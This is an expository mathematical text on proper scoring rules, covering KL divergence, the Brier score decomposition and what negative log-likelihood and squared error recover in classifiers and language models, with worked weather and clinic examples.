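In his 1902 book on statistical mechanics, the physicist J. Willard Gibbs studied the probabilities of the states of a physical system such as a gas. In modern terms, he proved that the canonical distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same average energy. His proof used an inequality equivalent to ln t ≤ t − 1.

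His theorem follows from Gibbs' inequality. If q is the canonical distribution, −ln q(y) is a constant plus a multiple of the energy of state y. Its average is therefore the same for every distribution p with the same average energy as q, including q itself. So the cross-entropy of p and q equals the entropy of q, and by the inequality the entropy of p can't be larger. For example, take three states with energies 0, 1 and 2. The canonical distribution q = (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and the distribution p = (5/7, 0, 2/7) both have an average energy of 4/7. The cross-entropy of p and q and the entropy of q are both 0.956, while the entropy of p is 0.598.

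Claude Shannon brought entropy into communication theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He proved that the entropy of a message source limits how far any code can compress its messages, and he noted that the same formula appears in statistical mechanics. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the other term, the KL divergence, in *On Information and Sufficiency* (1951). It measures how much evidence an average observation gives for one hypothesis over another. If p is true, an outcome y adds ln(p(y)/q(y)) to the evidence for p against q, and the KL divergence is the average of this quantity. They proved that it is never negative. They used the word "divergence" for the sum of the two directions, p against q and q against p (0.177 on the winter day), and later authors used it for just one direction.

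### Maximum likelihood

The likelihood of a forecast is the probability it gives to the whole dataset. For independent examples, this is the product of the probabilities it gives to each example, so for the hundred patients and an output v it is v⁹⁰(1 − v)¹⁰. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by −100 gives the average NLL. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation*, a chapter of statistics notes, gives the general form, in which the log-likelihood is divided by minus the number of examples. The forecast with the lowest average NLL is therefore the one that makes the data most probable. An output of 0.9 makes the patients' records about 39 times as probable as an output of 0.8, although the average NLLs differ by only 0.037.

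Gibbs' inequality applies to the labels in the file as well as to the process that produced them. The labels have distribution f, which is 0.9 ill and 0.1 healthy. The average NLL on the file is a cross-entropy with f in place of p, so it equals the entropy of f plus the KL divergence from f to the forecast. The best single forecast is f, where the divergence is zero, so maximum likelihood reproduces the frequencies in the data.

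### Continuous outcomes

Tomorrow's temperature can take any value on a scale, and each exact value has probability 0. A forecast is therefore a density, a curve whose area over a range gives the probability of that range. The penalty is −ln q(y), where q(y) is the height of the curve at the observed value. The first proof still works with integrals in place of sums, because the area under each curve is 1. Waghmare and Ziegel treat both cases together by defining densities relative to a reference measure, which for a finite set counts the classes. The equality condition is slightly looser, since q may differ from p at isolated points without changing the probability of any range.

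For continuous outcomes, a density can exceed 1, so the penalty, and therefore entropy, can be negative. A uniform density between 0 and 0.5 has height 2 and entropy −0.693. Entropy also depends on the units. Changing a temperature forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every height by 1.8, which adds ln 1.8, or 0.588, to both entropy and cross-entropy. The KL divergence stays the same because the added terms cancel. For two bell curves whose means are 1 °C apart and whose standard deviations are both 2 °C, the KL divergence is 1²/(2 × 2²) = 0.125 in either unit. According to Strimmer Lab, no other divergence from a proper scoring rule stays the same under every change of coordinates.

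### From small regret to close probabilities

Gibbs' inequality guarantees that a regret of exactly 0 means a perfect forecast. Real models never get there, so it matters whether a small regret means a good forecast. Pinsker's inequality, named after the Soviet mathematician Mark Pinsker, provides the guarantee:

KL divergence ≥ ½ (Σ |p(y) − q(y)|)²

On the winter day, the absolute differences add up to 0.4. Half the square of that is 0.08, just below the KL divergence of 0.085.

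With two classes, let p and q be the probabilities of the first. The differences add up to 2|p − q|, so the claim is that the KL divergence is at least 2(p − q)². Hold p fixed and subtract the second quantity from the first. The slope of the result with respect to q is

(q − p) × (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4)

Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The result decreases as q increases to p and increases after that. It is 0 at q = p, so it is never negative.

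With more than two classes, we can merge them into two groups, one with the classes whose probabilities the forecast underestimates and one with the rest. Within each group all the differences have the same sign, so merging doesn't change the sum of their absolute values. Merging also can't raise the KL divergence, because the original divergence equals the merged one plus an average of the divergences within the groups, which are never negative by Gibbs' inequality. Merging rain and snow lowers the winter day's divergence from 0.0851 to 0.0823, which is still above 0.08.

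The largest error in the probability of any event, such as "rain or snow", is half the sum of the absolute differences. With a regret of r, this error is therefore at most the square root of r/2. A regret of 0.005 means no event's probability is off by more than 0.05. However, a small error does not guarantee a small regret. A forecast that gives probability 0 to a class with a true probability of 0.001 has infinite regret, even if no event's probability is off by more than 0.001.

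### The unknown floor of language-model loss

For a language model, the identity holds for the next token in each context, so the average loss is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence of the model from the process that wrote it. Nobody knows how large either part is. A clerk could count outcomes for the hundred patients because they had the same symptom, but a passage of several hundred words hardly ever occurs twice, and each occurrence has only one continuation. In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English at about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter by having people guess the next letter.

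*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers 13 base models (models that have been through only the first stage of training, on text). OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If all the models face the same text in the same units, the entropy is the same for each and cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. The KL divergence then fell at the same rates as the loss, so the newer models are approaching the true distribution faster.

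Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two models can give a file the same probability, with a total NLL of 900. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, an uncorrected chart would understate the early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. The post also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. It expresses doubt about this, but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

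Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code might make them look better than they are. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and corrected for their tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which is some evidence that the choice of code matters little.

Losses from different companies are harder to compare. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan warns against comparing the heights of the two companies' curves, because each company uses its own data and units. Each test set has its own entropy, so a lower loss may only mean that the text is easier to predict.

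Even within one series of models, we cannot tell from the losses alone how much further they could fall. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The table shows what this improvement would mean for three possible values of the entropy. The last column uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the error in the later model's probability for any event, averaged over contexts.

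| Assumed entropy | KL at a loss of 0.99 | KL at a loss of 0.76 | Share of KL removed | Largest average error at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 33% | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 47% | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 79% | 0.17 |

The loss improves by 0.23 in every row, but that could be a third of the original gap to the floor or most of it. Because the KL divergence can't be negative, the entropy is at most the lowest loss any model reaches, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the test text wasn't in the training data, since a model that had memorised it could get a loss near 0. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.68 would rule out the bottom row, but ruling out the top row would take a loss below 0.30.

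Researchers sometimes estimate the floor by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the finding that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation. If the part of the loss above some constant follows the power law, that constant can be used to estimate the entropy. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated 1.69 per token for its training text, and Epoch AI's 2024 reanalysis of the same experiments estimated about 1.82. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest model in the data. Under a fixed power law, each doubling of computation removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor, so the improvements shrink. OpenAI's improvements have instead grown since early 2026, which could be because computation grew faster or because the methods improved. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against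 training computation, which would help distinguish these explanations.

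## Squared error on one-hot labels

The expected NLL of a forecast q is the entropy of the true distribution p plus the KL divergence KL(p‖q). The expected Brier score is also a sum of two parts, one that depends only on p and one that is zero only when q = p. The proof only involves expanding a square, and unlike the proof for NLL, it doesn't require the outputs to form a distribution.

### The decomposition

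For a list of numbers v, let ‖v‖² be the sum of the squares of its entries. The Brier score of q when class Y occurs is then ‖e_Y − q‖². Let E stand for the average over outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. The claim is

E‖e_Y − q‖² = E‖e_Y − p‖² + ‖p − q‖²

To prove it, insert p between the label and the forecast:

e_Y − q = (e_Y − p) + (p − q)

Squaring the entries and adding them up works as in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²:

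‖e_Y − q‖² = ‖e_Y − p‖² + 2(e_Y − p)·(p − q) + ‖p − q‖²

The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the products. Now average both sides over the outcomes. The last term doesn't depend on the outcome, so it stays as it is. In the cross term only e_Y varies, so its average is

2(E[e_Y] − p)·(p − q)

Entry k of e_Y is 1 with probability p(k) and 0 otherwise, so its average is p(k). Therefore E[e_Y] = p, the cross term averages to zero, and the claim follows.

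The table follows the terms through the winter day, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Class that occurs | True probability | ‖e_Y − p‖² | Cross term | ‖p − q‖² | Brier score of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Rain | 0.2 | 1.14 | −0.42 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 1.34 | −0.42 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Expected value | | 0.46 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

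On days with rain or snow, the cross term is negative and large enough to give q a lower squared error than the true distribution. On dry days it is positive, and the cross term averages to zero when each outcome is weighted by its true probability.

The identity also gives the value of E‖e_Y − p‖². Put a row of zeros in place of q, and it becomes E‖e_Y‖² = E‖e_Y − p‖² + ‖p‖². A one-hot label contains a single 1, so the left side is 1 and

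E‖e_Y − p‖² = 1 − Σ p(y)²

For the winter day this is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. It depends only on p, so no model can reduce it. The regret, ‖p − q‖², is a sum of squares, so it is zero only if q = p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

So a perfect model doesn't score 0 unless every outcome is certain. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists the belief that a perfect model scores 0 first among the mistakes medical researchers make with the score. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities of 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecasts equalled those probabilities. The median score, in the two-class form (q − y)², was 0.167. To score 0, every forecast must be 0 or 1 and correct, and Hoessly treats such a score as a possible sign of overfitting or a mistake.

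Unlike the KL divergence, the squared distance is symmetric in p and q and always finite. The forecast (0.8, 0.2, 0) gives snow a probability of 0, but the true probability is 0.1. The forecast's regret is infinite under NLL but 0.02 under the Brier score, a third of q's regret.

### Why squared error recovers probabilities

The proof used only one fact about the labels, that their average is p. The same steps work for any numerical target T with mean m and finite variance. For an output a,

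E(T − a)² = E(T − m)² + (m − a)²

Squared error therefore recovers a mean, whatever the target. For one-hot labels, that mean is the list of class probabilities. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, states that the probability of a yes-or-no event equals the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A one-hot label is a list of such variables, one per class.

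Absolute error recovers the median instead, and this can change which forecaster scores better. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knows how the price behaves always forecasts its true mean for the next day, which is more than twice the median, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

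Gneiting also reports a result that Savage published in 1971. Apart from a constant multiplier, squared error is the only loss that depends just on the difference between forecast and outcome and still recovers the mean. This result concerns targets that can take any value in an interval. For labels of 0 and 1, the penalty −ln(1 − |y − q|) also depends only on the difference, and it recovers the probability too. (It is NLL, written in an unusual way.)

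### Outputs that don't add up to 1

The proof doesn't require the entries of q to be positive or add up to 1, so the identity holds for any list of numbers. The outputs (1, 1, 1), which scored better than the true distribution under NLL, get a Brier score of 2 every day, which is 0.46 plus a squared distance of 1.54 from p. A network trained on squared error could therefore omit softmax, and its best output would still be p.

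Outputs that don't sum to 1 also raise the Brier score by the same amount whatever the outcome. For example, the outputs (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) add up to 1.2. Subtracting a third of the excess from each output lowers the score by 0.2²/3, or about 0.013, on dry, rainy and snowy days alike. This is a special case of the theorem Predd and colleagues prove about beliefs that break the laws of probability.

The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Brier scoring rule is strictly proper scoring rule* gives a longer proof, which uses the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. It replaces the last probability with 1 minus the others and sets the derivatives to zero, which shows that the error p(y) − q(y) is the same for every class. The errors add up to 0, so each of them is 0. The decomposition reaches the same result without using derivatives or the condition on the sum.

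### Other ways to code the classes

Suppose a developer instead numbers the classes, with dry weather as 1, rain as 2 and snow as 3, and trains a model to output a single number. The mean label on the winter day is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4, so expected squared error is lowest at 1.4. But the distributions (0.8, 0, 0.2), with no chance of rain, and (0.6, 0.4, 0), with no chance of snow, also have a mean of 1.4. The output therefore doesn't determine the probabilities. It also depends on the arbitrary numbering of the classes. If rain is 1 and dry weather is 2, the mean becomes 1.9.

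Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem gives a general test for codings that assign each class a number or a list of numbers. The penalty is the squared distance between the code of the class that occurred and the average code under the forecast. By the same algebra as before, the regret is the squared distance between the average codes under p and q. The rule is always proper, and it is strictly proper exactly when no two distributions have the same average code.

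The codes 1, 2 and 3 fail because they lie on a line, and many mixtures of three points on a line have the same average. Three codes at the corners of a triangle work, since only one mixture of the corners gives each point in the triangle. In general, K classes need codes with at least K − 1 entries. With two classes, one number is enough, which is why (q − y)² works. The two codes don't have to be 0 and 1. If ill patients have the label 1 and healthy ones −1, the average label in the file is 0.8, and the probability of illness is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

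Three classes could therefore be coded with two entries: (0, 0) for dry weather, (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for snow. Squared error on these codes is strictly proper, but its regret counts only the errors on rain and snow. For the winter forecast q the regret is 0.02, although q's largest error is on dry weather. One-hot codes take one more entry, but they are all equally far apart, so squared error treats all classes alike.

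### Real-valued targets

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will be either −10 °C or 10 °C, with equal probability, depending on which of two air masses arrives. Predicting 0 °C minimises the expected squared error, even though that temperature will not occur. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) describes the same problem in robotics. Two different settings of a robot arm's joints can put its hand in the same place, but the average of those settings may not. To recover the whole distribution, Bishop uses NLL to train a network that outputs the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves.

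A forecaster who announces a full distribution for the temperature can still be scored by squared error, (y − mean of the forecast)². *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) shows that the expected penalty is the squared difference between the forecast mean and the true mean, plus the variance of the outcome. Every forecast with the right mean has the lowest expected penalty, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. In the example, a forecast that is certain of 0 °C has the same expected penalty as the true distribution.

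*Properization* (2018) explains that adding the variance of the forecast to the penalty, to make the forecaster account for the spread, gives a rule that isn't even proper. Under this rule, a forecaster always gains by claiming that the variance is 0.

A better remedy is to use a separate label for each temperature t, equal to 1 if tomorrow's temperature is at most t and 0 otherwise. Squared error recovers the probability that each label is 1, and these probabilities together determine the whole distribution. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) proves that, for a single t, the expected penalty is the squared error in the predicted probability plus G(1 − G), where G is the true probability that the temperature is at most t.

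Integrating these penalties over all t gives the continuous ranked probability score. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular scoring rule for real-valued quantities in meteorology. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. In the example, the true probability is 0.5 for every t from −10 to 10, while the forecast that is certain of 0 °C assigns either 0 or 1. The squared difference is therefore 0.25 over a range of 20 degrees, so the regret is 5. The true distribution has an expected score of 5, and the forecast of 0 °C has an expected score of 10.

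### Whether mean squared error is proper

Some texts say that mean squared error is not a proper scoring rule but the Brier score is. One example is Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which also describe the Brier score as mean squared error applied to probabilities. The two statements are compatible because of how he uses the terms.

Valdenegro-Toro calls a rule proper only if the true distribution alone gets the best score, which is usually called "strictly proper". He uses "mean squared error" for the penalty on the mean of a forecast for a real number, and objects that it ignores the standard deviation. He is right under these definitions. In the more common terms, squared error on the mean of a forecast is proper but not strictly proper, while squared error on one-hot labels is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel classify the penalty on the mean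 the same way, as does *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026).

The Brier score is strictly proper because the true probabilities have a lower expected score than any other forecast. He instead gives as the reason that the score can be zero only if the model predicts the true probabilities. That is true if the score compares the forecast with the true probabilities, but in practice developers have only one-hot labels. Against those, the true probabilities for the winter day have an expected score of 0.46.

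### The Gaussian connection

A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve, with a centre μ and a standard deviation σ. Its NLL at an outcome y is

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln σ + ½ ln(2π)

If σ is constant, the squared error is the only term in the Gaussian NLL that depends on the forecast, so minimising squared error is the same as minimising NLL among Gaussians with that σ. Squared error is strictly proper for this set because the mean determines the whole distribution. For this reason Waghmare and Ziegel make an exception for location families, which are sets of distributions that differ only by a shift.

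Squared error can be used for classification, where the labels are zeros and ones. Bishop points out that least squares does not assume Gaussian data. A Gaussian centred on (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) describes one-hot labels poorly, since it gives almost all its probability to vectors that can't be labels. But its best centre is still the mean label, p, which is all the decomposition requires.

If the model also outputs σ, NLL recovers the variance as well. When μ equals the true mean and v is the true variance, the part of the expected loss that depends on σ is v/(2σ²) + ln σ, which is lowest at σ² = v. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained networks this way on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise. They compared this with the common shortcut of training several networks on squared error and using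 the spread of their outputs as the uncertainty. Learning the variance worked better, as expected, because each network in the shortcut estimates only the mean, and their estimates can agree however noisy the data are.

Even with σ, the model learns only the mean and standard deviation of the distribution. For the two air masses, it would output 0 °C and 10 °C, and the resulting bell curve is highest at 0 °C, a temperature that never occurs.

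### Three scales for the Brier score

Published Brier scores use three scales. The table shows the expected scores of a forecast of 0.9 for a patient whose true probability of illness is 0.9, and of the two winter-day forecasts.

| Convention | Range | Patient | Winter day, p | Winter day, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the classes | 0 to 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Half the sum | 0 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
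| Sum divided by the number of classes, K | 0 to 2/K | 0.09 | 0.153 | 0.173 |

In the halved form, (q − y)², the lowest expected score is p(1 − p) and the regret is (p − q)², as *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) notes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and Valdenegro-Toro divide the sum of squared errors by the number of classes, which is the same as halving when there are two classes. With 1,000 classes, a uniform prediction of 0.001 per class scores 0.999 when the squared errors are summed but about 0.001 when that sum is divided by the number of classes, which can make an uninformative model look excellent.

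By default, scikit-learn's `brier_score_loss` halves the sum of squared errors when there are two classes but not when there are more. If a developer merges two of three classes and reruns the function, the score will therefore fall partly because the scale has changed. Since version 1.7, users can choose the scaling with the `scale_by_half` option.

Even on one scale, scores are hard to compare across datasets because the part that no model can reduce differs between them, as with NLL. Hoessly compares events with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. In the two-class form, perfect forecasts have expected scores of 0.09 and 0.16, a difference of 0.07, while forecasting 0.2 for the event with probability 0.1 adds only 0.01. A perfect model on one group of patients can therefore score worse than a flawed model on another.

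## From one distribution to a conditional distribution

So far we have considered one true distribution p and one forecast q. A classifier receives many inputs, and each input x has its own true distribution over the labels, written p(·|x), where the dot stands for the whole list of labels. The earlier proofs still apply once we average over the inputs.

### Averaging over inputs

Let P(x) be the probability that input x occurs. To find the expected loss, we can first average the penalty over the labels for a fixed input, and then average the results over the inputs:

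expected loss = Σ P(x) S(q(·|x), p(·|x))

The sum runs over all inputs, and S(q, p) is the expected penalty of forecast q when labels come from p. Each term contains the forecast for only one input, so if the model's output can be set separately for each input, minimising the sum means minimising every term. If S is strictly proper, the term for x is lowest only at q(·|x) = p(·|x).

Suppose 60% of a clinic's patients have a cough and 40% have a rash. Of those with a cough, 90% are ill, and of those with a rash, 20% are ill. The table gives the expected losses of three models, with squared error in its two-class form.

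| Output for a cough | Output for a rash | Expected NLL | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.395 | 0.118 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 0.124 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.664 | 0.236 |

The last model ignores the symptom. The best it can do is to output 0.62, the share of ill patients in the whole clinic.

The regrets average in the same way. Under NLL, the model's regret is the sum over x of P(x) times the KL divergence from p(·|x) to q(·|x). Under the Brier score, it is the sum over x of P(x) times the squared distance between them. Errors on rare inputs therefore add little to the expected loss. Outputting 0.5 where the truth is 0.9 has an NLL regret of 0.368 on that input, but if the input makes up one example in a million, the expected loss rises by only 0.00000037. A model that can choose q(·|x) separately for each input still gets the rare input right when it minimizes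 the expected loss. A model too weak to represent every p(·|x) has to trade errors on one input against errors on another.

Waghmare and Ziegel state that a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of inputs and labels, the expected loss is lowest exactly when the forecast equals the true conditional distribution, almost surely. The forecasts must also vary with x regularly enough for the average to exist. The argument above proves one direction. For the other, if the input is constant, the conditional distribution is a single distribution, and the statement reduces to the definition of strict propriety. So a loss that recovers the conditional distribution in every problem must be strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel compare this to the role of squared error in estimating a conditional mean, and they credit the theorem to Tsyplakov (2011) and to Holzmann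 and Eulert (2014).

### Inputs that never occur

"Almost surely" means "except on a set of inputs with probability 0". If the clinic never sees children, every output for children gives the same expected loss, so two models can both reach the minimum even if one gives a feverish child a 1% chance of illness and the other gives 99%. A real network's output for children depends on its architecture, its initial weights and how it was trained on other inputs.

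For continuous inputs, the phrase also covers changes to the prediction at isolated points, such as single body temperatures. As with densities, these changes don't affect the expected loss.

The true conditional distribution doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. If coughs become rarer but the probability of illness given a cough stays at 0.9, the right output for a cough is still 0.9. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct output for an input that never appeared in training, even if that input later becomes common.

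### What the model can see

The true conditional distribution depends on what the forecaster has observed. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and puts a cup over it after it lands, so the outcome is already fixed. Ann hasn't seen the coin, so her best forecast is 0.5 for each face, with an expected NLL of 0.693. Ben looked under the cup, so he gives the correct face probability 1 and has a loss of 0. Cara caught a glimpse in poor light, and such glimpses are right 80% of the time, whichever face is up. She should give the face she thinks she saw probability 0.8, with an expected NLL of 0.500.

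All three forecasts are true conditional distributions, and none of them is the single real probability of heads. They differ because x differs, and the theorem applies to each person with their own x.

The lowest expected loss goes down, or at least never goes up, as the input carries more information. We could argue that a model can always ignore the extra information, but the inequality also follows from the shape of the entropy, as Waghmare and Ziegel's proof that entropy is concave makes clear. Suppose a clue divides the cases into two groups, with shares λ and 1 − λ and true distributions p₁ and p₂. Without the clue, the true distribution is the mixture m = λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂. If H is the lowest expected loss for a distribution, then

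H(m) = λS(m, p₁) + (1 − λ)S(m, p₂) ≥ λH(p₁) + (1 − λ)H(p₂)

The equality holds because the forecast m has the same expected loss whether or not we sort the cases into groups. The inequality holds because, within each group, no forecast has a lower expected loss than the group's own distribution. For a strictly proper rule, the two sides are equal only if the clue leaves the distribution unchanged. In the clinic, knowing the symptom lowers the best expected NLL from 0.664 to 0.395.

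This holds on average, but extra information can increase the uncertainty in an individual case. Suppose the hundred patients from the earlier example, 90 of whom are ill, take a blood test. Eighty test positive, and all of them are ill. Twenty test negative, and ten of them are ill. For a patient who tests negative, the best output falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the lowest expected NLL rises from 0.325 to 0.693. Averaged over all hundred patients, it drops to 0.139, because the other eighty cases are now certain. The new output is also better for the patients who test negative, since their expected NLL would be 1.204 if the model kept its old output of 0.9.

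A language model is given only the preceding text, so its target is the distribution of next words given that text, even if the writer knew exactly which word came next. A model that reads only the last thousand tokens has a different target from one that reads the last hundred thousand, and the second's lowest achievable expected loss is no higher than the first's.

### Labels as somebody recorded them

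The theorem concerns the labels in the data, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the clerk who records the hundred patients' diagnoses writes down the wrong one 10% of the time, at random. Among patients with the symptom, the proportion recorded as ill is expected to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 0.82 is the output with the lowest expected loss. In general, if the true probability of illness is p and the error rate is e, the model's target is

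r = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.1, r lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A model trained on these records should never be more than 90% confident, even about a patient whose condition is obvious, because one record in ten is wrong.

If the error rate is known and below one half, we can solve for p. With a 10% error rate, an output of 0.82 gives p = (0.82 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.9. The correction fails if the error rate varies across inputs and the rates are unknown. The formula also changes if one kind of error is more common than the other. For example, if the clerk records 20% of ill people as healthy but makes no errors on healthy people, the target for p = 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

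Testing on records with the same errors won't reveal the problem, because a model that predicts the clerk's labels will score better than one that gives the medically correct probability. Against the noisy labels, an output of 0.82 has an expected squared error of 0.1476, while the medically correct output of 0.9 has 0.1540.

Sometimes the label is a matter of opinion. If seven in ten annotators call a comment rude, a model trained on one randomly chosen annotator's verdict per comment should output a probability of 0.7 for "rude". This probability describes the annotators, so a different pool of annotators could have a different true distribution.

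### Rebalanced classes

Developers often change the label distribution on purpose to balance the classes. When a disease affects 1% of patients, for example, a model can look accurate by predicting that everyone is healthy. If a developer keeps every ill patient and a random one in 99 of the healthy ones, half of the remaining patients are ill.

Among patients whose inputs give them a true probability of illness of 0.10, 100 of every 1,000 are ill and 900 are healthy. The developer keeps all 100 ill patients and about 9.09 of the healthy ones, so 100/109.09, or 0.917, of the remaining patients are ill. A model trained on the balanced file should output 0.917 for these patients instead of 0.10.

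Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Discarding healthy patients at random multiplies the odds of illness by 99 at every input:

r/(1 − r) = 99 × p/(1 − p)

| True probability of illness | Best output after rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.917 |
| 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 |

The order of the patients doesn't change, so the model is still useful for deciding whom to examine first. But the probabilities have changed. Treating everyone with an output above 0.5 would in effect mean treating everyone whose true probability exceeds 1%, which may be sensible for a cheap drug but reckless for surgery.

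If the sampling rates are known, dividing the predicted odds of illness by 99 corrects for the sampling. In a network with a softmax output, this means subtracting ln 99, about 4.6, from the softmax input for illness. Multiplying the penalty on ill patients by 99 instead of discarding healthy ones changes the target in the same way and needs the same correction. The correction assumes that the chance of keeping a record depends only on its label. If the developer also preferred healthy patients with complete records, the factor would vary from input to input.

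### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model's loss scores one token at a time, and it is natural to suspect that it teaches the model only to look one token ahead. The chain rule of probability shows otherwise. The probability of a text y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

Q(y₁, …, yₙ) = q(y₁) × q(y₂|y₁) × … × q(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Taking −ln of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the total next-token NLL over a text equals the NLL of the whole text. Minimising the expected NLL therefore minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution over texts to the model's. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) start from this equivalence in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*

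A text of two tokens, giving the weather on two days as dry or wet, is enough to check this. The first day is dry with probability 0.5, and the second day repeats the first with probability 0.9. A model that ignores the first day gives each outcome probability 0.5 on the second. This is the correct overall frequency, but the regret on the second token is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Over whole sequences, the true probabilities are 0.45 for dry–dry and for wet–wet and 0.05 for each mixed pair, while the model gives all four 0.25. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25), which is also 0.368.

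A model with the right next-token probabilities in every context also has the right distribution over whole texts, so sampling from it one token at a time produces texts with their true frequencies. But small errors add up, and a regret of 0.01 per token becomes 10 over a thousand tokens.

The result holds only "almost surely", so the loss does not determine the model's predictions in contexts that have probability 0 in the data. This matters when the model generates text, because its contexts are then its own output instead of the real texts it was trained on. An exact model would never reach a context that has probability 0 in the data, since it would give probability 0 to the token that leads there, but an approximate model can.

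The best forecast gives each continuation the probability with which it follows the context in the corpus, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 30% of the sentences in a corpus that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". If the model sees only those words, the best forecast gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3. This is accurate about the corpus, so more training on the same corpus would not correct the error about Australia. More context changes the target. After the opening of a careful encyclopedia article, nearly all continuations may be "Canberra", and the best forecast then gives "Canberra" a probability close to 1. A model that minimises this loss reproduces true statements to the extent that people write them in similar contexts.

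### Hidden tasks and Bayes' rule

In many datasets, something unseen stays fixed throughout a sequence, such as the topic, the author's native language or the rule behind a list of examples. The conditional theorem then implies that the best predictor does Bayesian inference about this hidden variable, even though the loss has no term for it.

Suppose one coin lands heads 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Somebody picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly, and the model predicts each toss from the previous ones without being told which coin was picked.

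| Tosses so far | Probability that it is the 80% coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Heads | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Heads, heads | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| Heads, tails | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The middle column is the posterior, the probability of each hidden possibility after seeing the data. Bayes' rule gives it from the prior, which here is one half for each coin. The last column averages the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by the posterior. After one head it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution. It is the probability of the next toss given the previous tosses in the process that generated the data, so by the theorem, NLL and squared error recover it.

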